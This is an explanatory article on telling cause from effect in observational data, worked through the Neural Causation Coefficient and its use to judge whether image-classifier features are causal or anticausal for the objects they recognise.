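# Measuring whether features in an image classifier are causes or effects of the object they help recognise

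## What it means for a feature to be a cause or an effect of an object

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each object category in a fixed list. A higher score means the photograph is more likely to show an object of that category. Most classifiers of the past decade have been neural networks, which compute the scores in stages, each turning one list of numbers into another. Some of the numbers in the later stages vary with recognisable properties of the scene. One might be high when wheels are in view, another when asphalt is. Both help to recognise cars, since photographs of cars tend to show wheels and asphalt. But the asphalt is part of the reason the car is there, whereas the wheels are there because the car is.

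In *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016) asked whether statistics alone can distinguish features that are causes of an object from features that are effects of it. Researchers would normally use a randomised experiment to establish causation, but they can't run one on existing photographs. Photographs also don't show the order of events, and people usually take them to show something in particular, which distorts how often things appear together. The group therefore looked for statistical traces of causal direction in the data. Judging whether such a method is right requires first defining a correct answer, which takes some care.

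### From photograph to class score

The version of the paper that the group published in 2017 used an 18-layer ResNet, a design from He, Zhang and colleagues' *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). The network takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers in all. The first layer slides 64 small filters over the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixel values under it by fixed weights and adds up the results, which gives one grid of numbers per filter. Later layers do the same to the grids before them. The grids get coarser and more numerous, from 64 grids of 56 by 56 values to 512 grids of 7 by 7. After every two layers, the network adds the pair's input to its output, which makes training easier.

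At the end, the network averages each of the 512 grids over its 49 positions, which gives 512 numbers for each photograph. These numbers are the *units*. A *feature* is the property of the scene that a unit's value indicates, such as the presence of wheels.

The network built by He and colleagues turns the 512 numbers into scores for 1,000 categories. Lopez-Paz and colleagues instead trained a small second network, with two hidden layers, to turn those numbers into scores for twenty categories, including cars. If the network assigns probability *p* to a car being present, the *class score* for "car" is the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A score of 0 means a probability of 0.5, and a score of about 2.2 means 0.9.

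### Interventions, causes and confounders

Researchers who study causation commonly write down what causes what as a structural causal model. In the form that Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) give in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, each variable gets its value from a function of its direct causes and of a random term that covers everything the model leaves out. For a street scene with a car in it, a simple model might run:

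- asphalt := *f*₁(noise₁)
- car := *f*₂(asphalt, noise₂)
- wheels := *f*₃(car, noise₃)
- shadow := *f*₄(car, sunlight, noise₄)
- image := *G*(asphalt, car, wheels, shadow, sunlight, camera position)

The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, not just that the two are equal. An *intervention* replaces one of these lines and leaves the others unchanged. It may fix the variable at a constant (a hard intervention) or change the function or the noise (a soft one). One variable *causes* another if some intervention on it changes the other. If the car is towed away, the wheels and the shadow go with it, but the asphalt stays. If a floodlight removes the shadow, the car stays where it was. If there had never been asphalt on this spot, probably nobody would have parked there.

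The model describes what is present in a given scene at a given time. Over decades, asphalt is also an effect of cars, since towns pave roads because people own cars. Which causal claims are true depends on the variables chosen and the period over which they are followed.

A *confounder* is a third variable that causes both of the variables under study. If some of the photographs come from towns and others from open country, a town setting makes both asphalt and cars more likely. Asphalt and cars would then appear together more often in the collection even if asphalt had no influence on where people drive. A confounder can produce an entire association in this way, or distort one that is partly causal. Schölkopf and colleagues take from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach the principle that if two variables are statistically dependent, either the first causes the second, the second causes the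 first, or something else causes both. They add that we cannot tell which of these is true from observations of the two variables without further assumptions.

### Causal and anticausal features

The term "anticausal" comes from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012), which applied it to whole prediction problems. A problem is anticausal if a program predicts a cause from its effect, and causal if the prediction runs from cause to effect. Recognising a handwritten 7 is anticausal because the program infers the digit the writer intended from the image, and that intention caused the hand movement that produced the image. Predicting from a stretch of genome how the cell will splice it is causal. The direction mattered to Schölkopf and colleagues because they expected unlabelled examples to help in anticausal problems but not in causal ones. Researchers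 still use the term in this sense. For example, *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) applies it to estimating chemical concentrations from near-infrared spectra, where the concentration produces the spectrum.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues applied this distinction to individual features. A *causal feature* causes the object to be in the scene, and an *anticausal feature* is one that the object's presence causes. For cars, asphalt is a causal feature, while wheels and the car's shadow on a sunny day are anticausal features.

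A car classifier can use causal features even if recognising a car from its image is anticausal prediction, because "causal" describes what a unit stands in for. Each unit is a *proxy*, a measured number that stands in for something in the world. The car causes its wheels to be there, and the wheels affect the pixels that drive the wheel unit, so that unit stands in for an effect of the car. The asphalt unit stands in for a cause, because asphalt causes the car to be there and separately affects the pixels that drive the unit. Neither the pixels nor the unit causes the car to be there.

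These definitions don't cover what it means for one kind of thing to cause the presence of another across a collection of photographs. Lopez-Paz and colleagues start from a car driving over a bridge. Removing the car could leave the bridge and the river as they are, but removing the bridge would leave the car hanging in the air over the water, which no photograph would show. To generalise from single scenes, they define *C*(*A*, *B*) as the number of images in which removing the things of kind *A* would make the things of kind *B* disappear. *A* causes the presence of *B* if *C*(*A*, *B*) is sufficiently greater than *C*(*B*, *A*). In an invented example, 1,000 photographs show both asphalt and cars. Removing the asphalt would make the car disappear in 700 of them, and removing the car would make the asphalt disappear in 5. Asphalt therefore causes the presence of cars, even though the car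 would remain without the asphalt in the other 300.

The group uses the term *causal dispositions* of objects. They took the idea from the philosophers Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy places among those who hold that causation is fundamentally a matter of dispositions. The idea suits still photographs, which do not record one thing causing another. A bridge is able to hold up a car at any moment, including when the picture is taken.

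The count can serve as a definition even if nobody carries it out, but it must have an answer. For asphalt, the answer depends on what "removing" means. If the asphalt vanished from under a parked car, the car would still be there, resting on the gravel beneath. If nobody had ever laid the asphalt, the driver would have gone elsewhere and the car would not be there. Both readings give the same answer for the bridge, which is perhaps why it is such a good example. Asphalt is a cause of the car only on the second reading, which also fits the structural model above, where an intervention on asphalt comes before the line for the car.

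Wheels raise a different difficulty because they are part of the car. The philosopher David Lewis analysed causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise, much as the count does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* explains that he also required cause and effect to be distinct, so that neither is part of the other. You would not have written "Larry" if you had not written "rr", yet writing the two letters did not cause you to write the name. By that standard, a car doesn't cause its wheels. This matters here because Lopez-Paz and colleagues expected many anticausal features to be parts of the object, and therefore to lie inside the box that marks the object's place in the image. They later checked whether the features lay there by blacking out pixels.

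One can soften the objection by treating "a car is present" and "wheels are in view" as separate variables. Either can hold without the other, since a car can stand on blocks and a wheel can lean against a garage wall, and that is enough for a structural model. Still, the link from car to wheels holds mostly because of what a car is, while the link from car to shadow is physical, because the car blocks light. A statistical method might well detect one of these links and miss the other.

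### Three questions about one unit

When someone says that a unit is "causal" for cars, they may have any of three things in mind.

| Question | In the street scene | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Does the thing the unit signals cause the object, or the reverse? | Asphalt brings cars; cars bring wheels and shadows | Unknown until one finds out how the world works |
| Does the object's presence change the unit's value? | Tow the car away and see whether the wheel unit drops | Fixed: scene to pixels to unit |
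| Does the unit's value change the class score? | Set the wheel unit to zero and see whether the car score drops | Fixed: unit to score |

In the last two rows, the camera and the network's architecture determine the causal direction. Light from the street produces the pixels, and changing a pixel in the file doesn't change the street. Everything from the pixels onward is arithmetic in a fixed order, which can be written as a structural causal model without noise. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) does this for a small network in which the first hidden layer is computed from the input, the second from the first, and the score from the second. Setting a neuron to zero is then a hard intervention. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) likewise treats the pixels as joint causes of the classifier's output. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They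 Weave*, points out that interventions on single neurons reveal links only to downstream neurons, and so only recover the architecture that was already known.

The size of the effect in those two rows still has to be measured, and it may be zero. In the row about the thing itself, the direction is also unknown. Inspecting the weights can't show whether asphalt causes cars to be present or the reverse, because the weights would work the same way in either case.

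An answer to one question also does not carry over to another. Asphalt is a causal feature of cars, yet towing the car away will probably change the asphalt unit's value too, because the camera now captures the patch of road that the car was hiding. Wheels are in the scene because the car is, but inside the network the wheel unit's value raises the car score, so the causal direction between "wheels" and "car" is the reverse of the one in the scene.

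### The object in the scene and the label on the picture

So far, "the object" has meant the car in front of the camera. But a classifier learns from labels, and in most collections people assigned those labels by looking at the pictures. This raises the question of whether the image causes the label, rather than the label causing the image.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) includes a dialogue in which two fictional students disagree about whether supervised learning is causal. One reports the view from Schölkopf's lectures that reading handwritten digits is anticausal. The other argues that most supervised learning, including image classification, is causal, because people look at pixels and produce annotations, and the machine is supposed to imitate them. Lopez-Paz and Bottou worked on both this paper and the earlier *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*,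 which treats the car in a scene as the cause of its wheels.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, offer a practical test. If editing the image beforehand could have changed the annotation, then the image causes the annotation. For photographs of skin lesions, the answer depends on where the label comes from. If a dermatologist labels the lesion by looking at the picture, editing the picture could change the label, so prediction is causal. If the label comes from a biopsy, editing the picture would not change it, and prediction is anticausal because the disease produces the look of the lesion. Some cases remain unclear. A radiologist's report, for example, may rest on blood tests as well as the scan.

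In the street example, "car" can mean the physical car or the label given to the image, and the test separates the two. Erasing the car from the image file before the annotators see it changes the label but not the physical car. The image is therefore an effect of the car and a cause of the label. In *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, Neto (2020) also distinguishes the process in the world from the process in the annotator's head. He chooses to model the process in the world, in which an image's pixels cannot cause the cow it shows.

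Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, reject both views and propose that hidden variables cause both the image and the label. They object to the view that images cause labels because classifiers often fail on new kinds of pictures and are easy to fool, which should not happen if the step from image to label were stable. This objection seems too quick, because the annotators' labelling can be perfectly stable even when a network imitates it poorly. Their proposal of a hidden common cause suits the biopsy, where one tumour causes both the picture and the laboratory result. It suits street photographs less well, because the annotators saw the car only through the image, and a blurred picture makes a wrong label more likely whatever was in the street.

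The choice matters for the definitions because the 2016 preprint did not distinguish the object's presence in the image from its class label. It defined causal features as those that cause the object's presence, then glossed this as "those features that cause the object's class label". Read literally, the gloss reverses the example. An annotator writes "car" partly because wheels are visible, so wheels would be a causal feature of the label. Hardly any feature could be anticausal, since labelling a finished photograph changes nothing in it. The preprint also used "feature" for a number inside the network, so readers may take the claim to be about units and scores.

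The published paper refers instead to the object's presence in the scene, and to units as representing real-world entities. On that reading, wheels are anticausal again, and the causal direction does not depend on how anyone labelled the pictures. However, the available numbers do not directly measure either the wheels or the car. Lopez-Paz and colleagues therefore had to use a unit's value as a proxy for the wheels and the class score as a proxy for the car, and infer the direction between the wheels and the car from the apparent direction between the two numbers.

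## How a scatterplot can reveal which variable is the cause

Suppose a researcher runs a thousand street photographs through the network and plots the wheel unit's value against the car score, one point per photograph. A *direction test* is a method for guessing from these points, without an experiment, which variable is the cause. The points alone aren't enough, so the test also needs an assumption about how causes produce effects. Under that assumption, the data may contain a *causal footprint*, an asymmetry between the two variables that indicates which is the cause.

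### One set of data, three causal models

Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Let the noise E have the same distribution, independently of X, and let Y := X + E. There are nine equally likely combinations of X and E, sorted here by the value of Y. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

| Y | Possible (X, E) | Probability of Y | Mean of X | Variance of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
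| −2 | (−1, −1) | 1/9 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | (−1, 0), (0, −1) | 2/9 | −1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0 | (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, −1) | 3/9 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 | (0, 1), (1, 0) | 2/9 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1/9 | 1 | 0 |

The same data on X and Y could come from a model with the arrow reversed, which draws Y first, with the probabilities in the table, and then picks X at random from the values in that row. They could also come from a model with a confounder, a hidden variable that picks one of the nine combinations and sets X and Y accordingly. No amount of observational data on X and Y would separate these three models, but interventions would. If X is fixed at 1, Y becomes 0, 1 or 2 in the original model, and its distribution does not change in the other two. If Y is fixed at 2, X becomes 1 in the reversed model, and its distribution does not change in the others.

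The same construction works for practically any pair of continuous variables, as Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014) show in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*. The noise for each data point is the percentile of its Y among all cases with the same X. This noise is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever X is, so it is independent of X, and X and the noise together determine Y exactly. This gives a complete structural causal model from X to Y, and swapping X and Y gives one from Y to X.

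### Independence of cause and mechanism

In an example from Mooij and colleagues, X is the altitude of a weather station and Y is the mean temperature there. The distribution of altitudes depends on where people chose to build the stations, while the way temperature falls with altitude depends on the atmosphere. Closing half the mountain stations would therefore change the distribution of altitudes but not the temperature at the remaining stations.

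We can describe the same data the other way round, as a distribution of temperatures plus a rule that gives the likely altitudes for each temperature. Closing mountain stations then changes both parts. There are fewer cold readings, and a cold reading is now more likely to come from a fairly low station.

The assumption behind most direction tests is that the world resembles the first description: the distribution of the cause, P(X), contains no information about the mechanism, P(Y | X). This does not mean that X and Y are statistically independent, and they may be very closely related. Von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, explain it in terms of description length. If K is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a distribution, then, up to a constant,

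K(P(X, Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)).

When X causes Y, describing the cause, P(X), and the mechanism, P(Y | X), together is no shorter than describing them separately. In the wrong direction, describing P(Y) and P(X | Y) together is usually shorter, because both depend on the same cause and mechanism.

The assumption rules out the values of the cause fitting the mechanism by coincidence, but they can also fit it for a reason. *Analysis of cause-effect inference by comparing regression errors* (Blöbaum, Janzing and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of a designer who chooses the function after looking at the inputs, and of long adaptation in nature. A trained network is a function that somebody has fitted to its inputs, so the assumption is more plausible for cars and wheels than for the arithmetic inside a classifier.

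No program can compute K in general, so a practical test needs a narrower assumption with measurable consequences. Most tests also assume that the noise is independent of the cause. Lopez-Paz and colleagues note that if this assumption fails, the model needs more variables, such as a confounder.

### The footprint of additive noise

Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008), in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, limited the ways in which noise can enter. In an *additive noise model*, the effect is a function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause:

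Y = f(X) + E, with E independent of X.

If a pair of variables fits such a model in one direction, it will almost never fit in the other direction. The three-value example was built to fit from X to Y. At every value of X, the noise Y − X is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, so its variance is always 2/3.

In the other direction, the best prediction of X from Y is Y/2, according to the table. The residual, X − Y/2, has variance 2/3 at Y = 0, where X is as uncertain as it was before Y was known. The variance falls to 1/4 at Y = ±1 and to 0 at Y = ±2, where Y determines X exactly. A different function of Y would not help, because at each Y it would only shift all the residuals by the same amount. The backward noise therefore depends on Y, so no additive noise model runs from Y to X.

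To apply this to real data, one fits a curve that predicts Y from X, subtracts the predictions from Y to get the residuals, and measures how strongly the residuals depend on X. One then swaps X and Y, repeats the process, and chooses the direction with the weaker dependence. The measure has to detect any kind of dependence, not just correlation, and a common choice is the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion. Mooij and colleagues proved that a version of this procedure finds the right direction given enough data, provided that an additive noise model holds in exactly one direction. On real pairs of variables, one of the best versions they tried found the right direction for 63% of them.

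They compare the two directions because it is hard to test each one separately. A fitted curve is never exactly right, so the residuals depend slightly on the input even in the true causal direction, and nobody had worked out how much dependence to allow for.

### Why means, variances and correlations are not enough

If X and E are instead Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/3, and Y := X + E as before, the best prediction of X from Y is still Y/2. But the remainder, E′, now has the same Gaussian distribution, with variance 1/3, at every value of Y. Because E′ doesn't depend on Y, the model X = Y/2 + E′ is as good an additive noise model as the original.

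This happens whenever the relation is linear and both the cause and the noise are Gaussian. If Y = αX + E, the backward slope is

β = α·var(X) / (α²·var(X) + var(E)),

and the backward noise is again Gaussian and independent of its input. A scatterplot of such data is an elliptical cloud, and a slice through it has the same width and shape wherever one cuts.

The Gaussian version has the same means as the three-value version, the same variances (2/3 for X and 4/3 for Y) and the same correlation, about 0.71. Only the three-value version has a footprint, so the footprint can't lie in those statistics. Correlation is the same whichever variable comes first. Y has the larger variance here, but that depends on the units used to measure each variable.

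The asymmetry appears only in higher moments, which are averages that involve third or higher powers. In both versions, X − Y/2 has zero correlation with Y. Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues (2012) point out in *Inferring deterministic causal relations* that one can always find a model with uncorrelated noise in either direction, so a test has to require full independence. If X − Y/2 were independent of Y, the average of (X − Y/2)²·Y² would be 1/3 × 4/3 = 4/9. It is 4/9 in the Gaussian version but 1/9 in the three-value version.

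A scatterplot hides the causal direction completely only when the relation is linear and the distributions are Gaussian. Shimizu and colleagues showed in 2006 that the direction of a linear relation can be identified if the noise is not Gaussian. Hoyer and colleagues then showed that it can also be identified for nearly any nonlinear function, even with Gaussian noise. Mooij and colleagues illustrate this with Y = tanh(X) + E, an S-shaped curve with Gaussian noise around it, in which X causes Y. As X changes, the distribution of Y moves up or down but keeps its shape, whereas the distribution of X changes in both shape and position as Y changes.

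The one exception, which Mooij and colleagues credit to Peters and Bühlmann, is a linear Gaussian system in which all the noise terms are known beforehand to be equally large. The variances then reveal the causal direction. Assuming equal noise makes sense only when the variables share a unit of measurement, and a network unit's value and a class score do not.

### Relations without noise

If Y is an exact function of X and always rises with it, predicting either variable from the other leaves no residuals to examine. Daniušis and colleagues found that where the points lie along the curve can still show which variable is the cause.

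Take a bent line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). It climbs with slope 1/2 until X = 1/2, where Y has reached 1/4, and with slope 3/2 after that. Spread the values of X evenly between 0 and 1. Half of the points then have a Y below 1/4, which is a density of 2, and the other half share the remaining three quarters of the range, at a density of 2/3. In general, a flat stretch of the function squeezes points together and a steep stretch pulls them apart:

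density of Y at f(x) = density of X at x / f′(x),

where f′ is the slope. For an evenly spread X, the density of Y is simply 1/f′, which is also the slope of the inverse function from Y back to X.

If Y were the cause instead, the mechanism would be the function from Y to X, which has slope 2 below Y = 1/4 and slope 2/3 above it. The density of Y is also 2 below 1/4 and 2/3 above it, so the process that produced Y would have had to concentrate its values exactly where the mechanism is steep. If X is the cause, the bend in the line is enough to explain this concentration.

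Causes are rarely spread evenly, so Daniušis and colleagues assume something weaker, that the density p(x) of the cause is uncorrelated with the logarithm of the slope:

∫ p(x) log f′(x) dx = ∫ log f′(x) dx, approximately, over the range from 0 to 1.

The left side is the average log slope at the data points, and the right side is the average along the whole range. The right side can't be positive, because the slope averages 1 and the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. We can therefore rescale both variables to run from 0 to 1, compute the average log slope at the data points, and infer that X is the cause if it is negative. In practice, one sorts the points by X and averages log(Δy/Δx) over neighbours. For the bent line the result is −0.14, and with X and Y swapped it is +0.14. A straight line gives 0 both ways, so the method can't tell which variable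 is the cause.

Daniušis and colleagues assume that the density is unrelated to the slope, and they call this the most delicate part of their theory. *Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference* (Janzing, Steudel and colleagues, 2014) offers a further argument for the assumption. A function that rises from 0 to 1 over a range of length 1 has an average slope of 1, so its slope can be 10 or more on at most a tenth of that range. If most of the observed points fall in that tenth, it is hard to believe that their positions are unrelated to the function. Points that gather on a flat stretch are much less suspicious, because a function can be flat almost everywhere.

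The rule can fail, for example when X is the cause and the line is bent as before, but a quarter of the points lie in the flat half and three quarters in the steep half. Y is then spread perfectly evenly, the average log slope at the points is +0.13, and the rule wrongly identifies Y as the cause. Photo-editing software deliberately produces such data in histogram equalisation, where it chooses a brightness curve to suit the picture, so that the new brightness values are spread as evenly as possible.

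### Comparing prediction errors

Most real relations have some noise, and the amount can vary across the scatterplot. Blöbaum and colleagues handle this by rescaling both variables to the same range, predicting each from the other, and taking the direction with the smaller average squared error as the causal one.

This can work because noise affects the two predictions differently. If the bent line is drawn with a thick pen to represent the noise, the error in predicting Y from X depends on the line's vertical thickness, and the error in predicting X from Y depends on its horizontal thickness. Where the slope is 1/2, the horizontal thickness is twice the vertical, so the squared error in the backward prediction, from Y to X, is four times as large as in the forward one. Where the slope is 3/2, it is 4/9 as large. With X spread evenly and the noise the same size everywhere, the backward squared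 error averages (4 + 4/9)/2, or about 2.2 times the forward squared error, because the flatter half raises it more than the steeper half lowers it.

As the noise shrinks towards zero, the ratio of backward to forward error approaches

∫ v(x) p(x) / f′(x)² dx,

where v(x) is the variance of the noise at x, scaled to average 1 over the data. Blöbaum and colleagues proved that this limit is at least 1 for smooth rising functions, and exactly 1 only for straight lines. (Rounding off the corner of the bent line makes it smooth and hardly alters the ratio.) The proof needs the slope f′(x) to be uncorrelated with the product v(x)p(x), a version of the independence assumption that covers the noise as well. It doesn't tell us how small the noise has to be, although in their experiments the asymmetry often held at realistic levels.

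The additive noise test does not allow noise whose size varies with the cause, since such noise isn't independent of the cause. Lopez-Paz and colleagues used a model that does allow it,

Y = f(X) + v(X)·E,

where v(X) is now a factor that scales the noise. This makes the footprint harder to find, because a changing spread no longer counts against a direction. In the three-value example, somebody who believed that Y was the cause could now explain why the variance of X falls from 2/3 to 1/4 to 0. They still couldn't explain why the noise takes three values at Y = 0 and only two at Y = ±1, since rescaling doesn't change how many values there are.

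Comparing errors fails when most of the noise is on the steep part of the curve. On the bent line, it picks the wrong variable as the cause when the flat half contributes less than about 16% of the total noise variance, either because few points lie there or because the noise there is small. The slope rule gave the wrong answer when a quarter of the points were in the flat half and the noise had constant size. In that case, the backward error is still a third larger than the forward error, so comparing errors gives the right answer.

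The result also depends on the scaling. If the variables in the three-value example are rescaled to equal variances, both errors are exactly 1/2 and the test can't identify the cause, even though the backward noise depends on Y. If they are rescaled to equal ranges, the errors are 1/24 forwards and 1/12 backwards, so the test identifies X as the cause, but because of how far the extreme values reach rather than because of the slope argument. *Nonparametric Quantile-Based Causal Discovery* (Tagasovska, Vatter and Chavez-Demoulin, 2018) compares errors for many quantiles instead of only for the mean, which takes account of the whole distribution around the curve. This method still can't identify the cause when the relation is linear and the noise is Gaussian.

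### Confounding and selection

Every test so far assumes that one of the two variables causes the other. Suppose that a hidden variable Z takes the values −1, 0 and 1, that X is an exact copy of Z, and that Y = Z + E. The data are identical to those in the table and perfectly fit an additive noise model from X to Y, but changing X would not change Y. The slope rule and the comparison of errors fail in the same way, because an exact copy of a hidden cause is statistically identical to the cause. A similar problem may affect units and class scores, since the network computes both from the same pixels.

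If X and Y are both noisy readings of Z and their noise has the same distribution, they are interchangeable, and no test can single out either as the cause. If X has much less noise than Y, X is nearly an exact copy of Z and looks like the cause of Y. Mooij and colleagues found that some methods still did reasonably well on simulated pairs when they added a confounder to a real causal link, but they do not claim that the methods can tell such a link from pure confounding. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) cites earlier work that used additive noise to detect pure confounding, "with some success".

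Selection can create a footprint or remove one. Mooij and colleagues describe a mechanic who sees only cars that will not start. Among those cars, a good battery makes a broken starter motor more likely, though neither part affects the other. In the three-value example it is enough to lose the two most extreme rows of the table, Y = −2 and Y = 2. Seven combinations remain:

(−1, −1), (−1, 0), (0, −1), (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1).

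Swapping X and Y gives the same list, so the direction can't be recovered from it. Losing points from one part of the range can even reverse the conclusion. On the bent line, removing two thirds of the points in the flat half produces exactly the arrangement that made the slope rule fail. This matters for photographs because people choose what to photograph and which pictures to keep.

### Discrete values and the wrong kind of noise

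The slope rule divides by the gap between neighbouring values, so it fails when values repeat, as they do after rounding. Daniušis and colleagues skip such points, and Mooij and colleagues suggest merging them and weighting the result. When the data are noisy, adding more points brings neighbours closer together in X but not in Y, so the average of log(Δy/Δx) grows without limit. The usual remedy is to compute the average in both directions and compare the two, although Janzing and colleagues concede that the noisy case is not well understood.

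Additive noise can work with whole numbers, as the three-value example shows. *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models* (Peters et al., 2009) treats ordinary integers separately from cyclic values, which start again after the last one. With cyclic values such as weekdays, the evidence of causal direction can easily disappear. Suppose that a shop receives orders evenly through the week and delivers each one after a random delay that does not depend on the order day. Deliveries are then also spread evenly through the week, and the delay is independent of the delivery day too. Adding the delay to the order day therefore models the data as well as subtracting it from the delivery day. Adding noise has no natural meaning for unordered categories such as "bus" and "dog".

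The noise may also not be additive. If it multiplies a positive cause, for example, the spread of Y grows with X, and the additive model will usually fail in both directions. Taking logarithms fixes this by turning the multiplication into addition. Zhang and Hyvärinen's post-nonlinear model, Y = g(f(X) + E), covers cases like this by applying a further invertible function g to the sum, but Blöbaum and colleagues describe it as significantly harder to fit. The choice of scale therefore matters for a classifier. Converting log-odds to a probability compresses differences near 0 and 1, so noise that is additive in the log-odds for "car" is not additive in the probability.

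Many programs choose whichever causal direction fits the data better, which hides cases where both directions fit or neither does. Prakash, Xia and Erosheva (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery*, recommend testing each direction separately instead. If the data contradict only one direction, that is evidence for the other. If they contradict both, something is wrong with the assumptions. If they contradict neither, the direction remains undetermined, as with linearly related Gaussian variables or a small sample.

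## The Neural Causation Coefficient and how far to trust it

Each direction test described so far checks for a pattern in the data that researchers chose in advance. Lopez-Paz and colleagues instead trained a neural network to find such patterns itself, using scatterplots whose causal direction they knew. They preferred this to running several tests side by side because they expected any list of patterns to be tedious to maintain and probably incomplete. Their network, the *Neural Causation Coefficient* (NCC), takes a scatterplot and returns a number between 0 and 1 that indicates which variable is more likely to be the cause.

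### From a scatterplot to a single number

Most neural networks take a fixed number of inputs in a fixed order. A scatterplot can have fifty points or fifty thousand, and their order means nothing. NCC gets round this by processing every point in the same way and then averaging:

NCC(S) = ψ( (1/m) · Σⱼ φ(xⱼ, yⱼ) ).

Here S is a scatterplot with m points. A small network, φ, turns each point (xⱼ, yⱼ) into a list of 100 numbers, its embedding. Averaging the m embeddings gives 100 numbers for the whole scatterplot, from which a second small network, ψ, computes the verdict.

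Averages over the points can contain evidence of causal direction. In the three-value example, the average of (X − Y/2)²·Y² was smaller than the product of the averages of (X − Y/2)² and Y², which showed that X − Y/2 and Y were dependent. If φ computed those three quantities for each point, ψ could detect the dependence from their averages alone. Older methods of this kind fixed φ in advance, but NCC trains φ and ψ together, so φ can learn to compute quantities whose averages help ψ get the direction right.

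Both networks have two hidden layers of 100 units, which makes about 31,000 adjustable parameters in all. Each layer rescales its values to a common range and, during training, switches off a random quarter of its units so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. The group chose these settings by comparing accuracy on 10,000 artificial scatterplots held out of training. NCC's computation grows in proportion to the number of points, whereas the computation for kernel-based additive noise tests grows with the cube of that number. With ten times as many photographs, NCC would therefore need ten times the computation, and those tests would need a thousand times as much.

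The training label is 0 if the first variable causes the second and 1 if the second causes the first. Nothing in the formula forces the two answers to agree when somebody swaps the axes, so the group trained a combined output:

½ · (1 − NCC(x, y) + NCC(y, x)).

If the raw output is 0.2 for one order of the axes and 0.7 for the other, the combined output is 0.75, and swapping the axes gives 0.25. These two combined outputs always add up to 1. A combined output near 1 means that X causes Y, whereas a raw output near 1 means that Y causes X.

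### Training data with a known direction

Researchers have collected only about a hundred real pairs of variables with an agreed causal direction, too few to train a network. Lopez-Paz and colleagues therefore wrote a program that generates artificial scatterplots. For each one, the program:

1. draws the values of the cause from a mixture of one to five Gaussians with random centres, widths and weights;
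2. draws a smooth random curve, a spline with four or five knots, to serve as the mechanism;
3. draws Gaussian noise of a random overall size, and multiplies it at each x by the height of another random spline, so that the spread can vary across the plot;
4. adds the noise to the curve to get the effect.

The cause, the curve and the finished effect are each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, so the network can't use the units of measurement to tell cause from effect. Each scatterplot then enters the training set in both orders, labelled 0 for (x, y) and 1 for (y, x). The network trained for 10,000 steps on 16 scatterplots at a time, or 32 counting both orders, so training used about 160,000 different scatterplots.

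The program draws the cause, the curve and the noise separately, which builds in the independence of cause and mechanism. NCC therefore learns to recognise asymmetry only from examples where that assumption holds. The training set also contains no confounders, selection or rounded values.

The recipe, taken literally, makes most of the scatterplots very noisy. The overall size of the noise and the height of the second spline each range from 0 to 5. When both are 2.5, the noise is four to six times as large as the variation in the curve, depending on whether the paper's notation gives a variance or a standard deviation. In such a plot, the average of Y barely changes with X, and the changing spread of Y may be the clearer clue.

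### Unrelated variables

A network trained only on pairs where one variable causes the other will still return a score for two unrelated variables, possibly with high confidence. In the training data, the cause often has a lumpy mixture distribution, while the effect tends to look smoother because it has added Gaussian noise. A network could therefore get many of the scatterplots right by picking the lumpier variable as the cause, without using any information about whether the two vary together.

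This was a concern for the image experiment, where Lopez-Paz and colleagues expected weak dependence between any one unit and a class score, because all the other units act as extra noise. They therefore trained a variant of NCC with a third kind of example, made by shuffling a scatterplot's x-values among its points and labelling the result ½. The points (1, 10), (2, 20) and (3, 30) might become (2, 10), (3, 20) and (1, 30). Each variable keeps its own distribution, so the lumpy one is still lumpy, but picking it is no longer the right answer. To do well, the network has to use information about how the two variables vary together.

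An output of ½ can now mean either that the variables are unrelated or that they are related in a way that hides the direction, as in the linear Gaussian case. A weak causal relation may also produce an output near ½, because its plot resembles a shuffled one. The distance from ½ therefore depends on both the strength of the relation and how clearly the data indicate a direction.

### The Tübingen cause-effect pairs

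The usual test of such methods is the Tübingen collection, which Mooij and colleagues assembled from real measurements. It consists of pairs of variables whose causal direction is considered known, such as from altitude to temperature, from a car's horsepower to its fuel consumption, or from age to height. Lopez-Paz and colleagues used a version with 100 pairs. NCC found the right direction for 79% of them, as did the variant with shuffled examples. The best earlier method, which Lopez-Paz had published with other co-authors in 2015, reached 75% in a new run, since its published result was for an older version of the collection. The group chose the network by its accuracy on artificial data, so it was not tuned on the Tübingen pairs.

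With 100 independent pairs, the standard error of the 79% is

√(0.79 × 0.21 / 100) ≈ 0.041,

or about four percentage points, which puts the 95% interval at roughly 71% to 87%. Guessing would give 50%, so NCC clearly detects something. Its lead over the earlier method is another matter. Both methods faced the same pairs, so only the pairs on which they disagreed can show which is better. The most favourable case for NCC is that it got right everything the earlier method got right, plus four more. If the methods were equally good, four disagreements would all fall on the same side one time in eight. Any other pattern of disagreement would be weaker evidence still.

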